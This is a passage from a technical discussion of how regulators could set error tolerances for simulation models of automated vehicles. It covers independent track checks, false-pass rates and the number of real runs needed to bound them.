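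Euro NCAP addresses part of the objection by setting separate limits for each group of scenarios, which is feasible because its tests are few and well defined. An EU or UN regulation has to cover shuttles, lorries and robotaxis, and a table of limits for all of them would be very long. For rules this broad, it is reasonable to let the manufacturer justify the tolerance, but the value of that justification depends on independent checks. If the authority chose some of the comparison runs and measured the error on a track, it would have evidence that the manufacturer could not have tuned. The EU regulation allows this but does not require it.

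An authority could also fix the acceptable rate of false passes and calculate the margin from it. At a rate of 1%, the biased twin in the false-pass calculation needs a margin of 1.23 m, while an unbiased twin with a spread of 0.1 m would need only 0.23 m. The same false-pass rate would then apply to parking and to emergency stops, and a more accurate twin would need a smaller margin. The difficulty is that, to show with 95% confidence and without assuming a normal distribution that at most 1% of predicted passes are false, a manufacturer would need 299 independent real runs without a false pass, compared with the 23 track runs Fremont and colleagues carried out in total.
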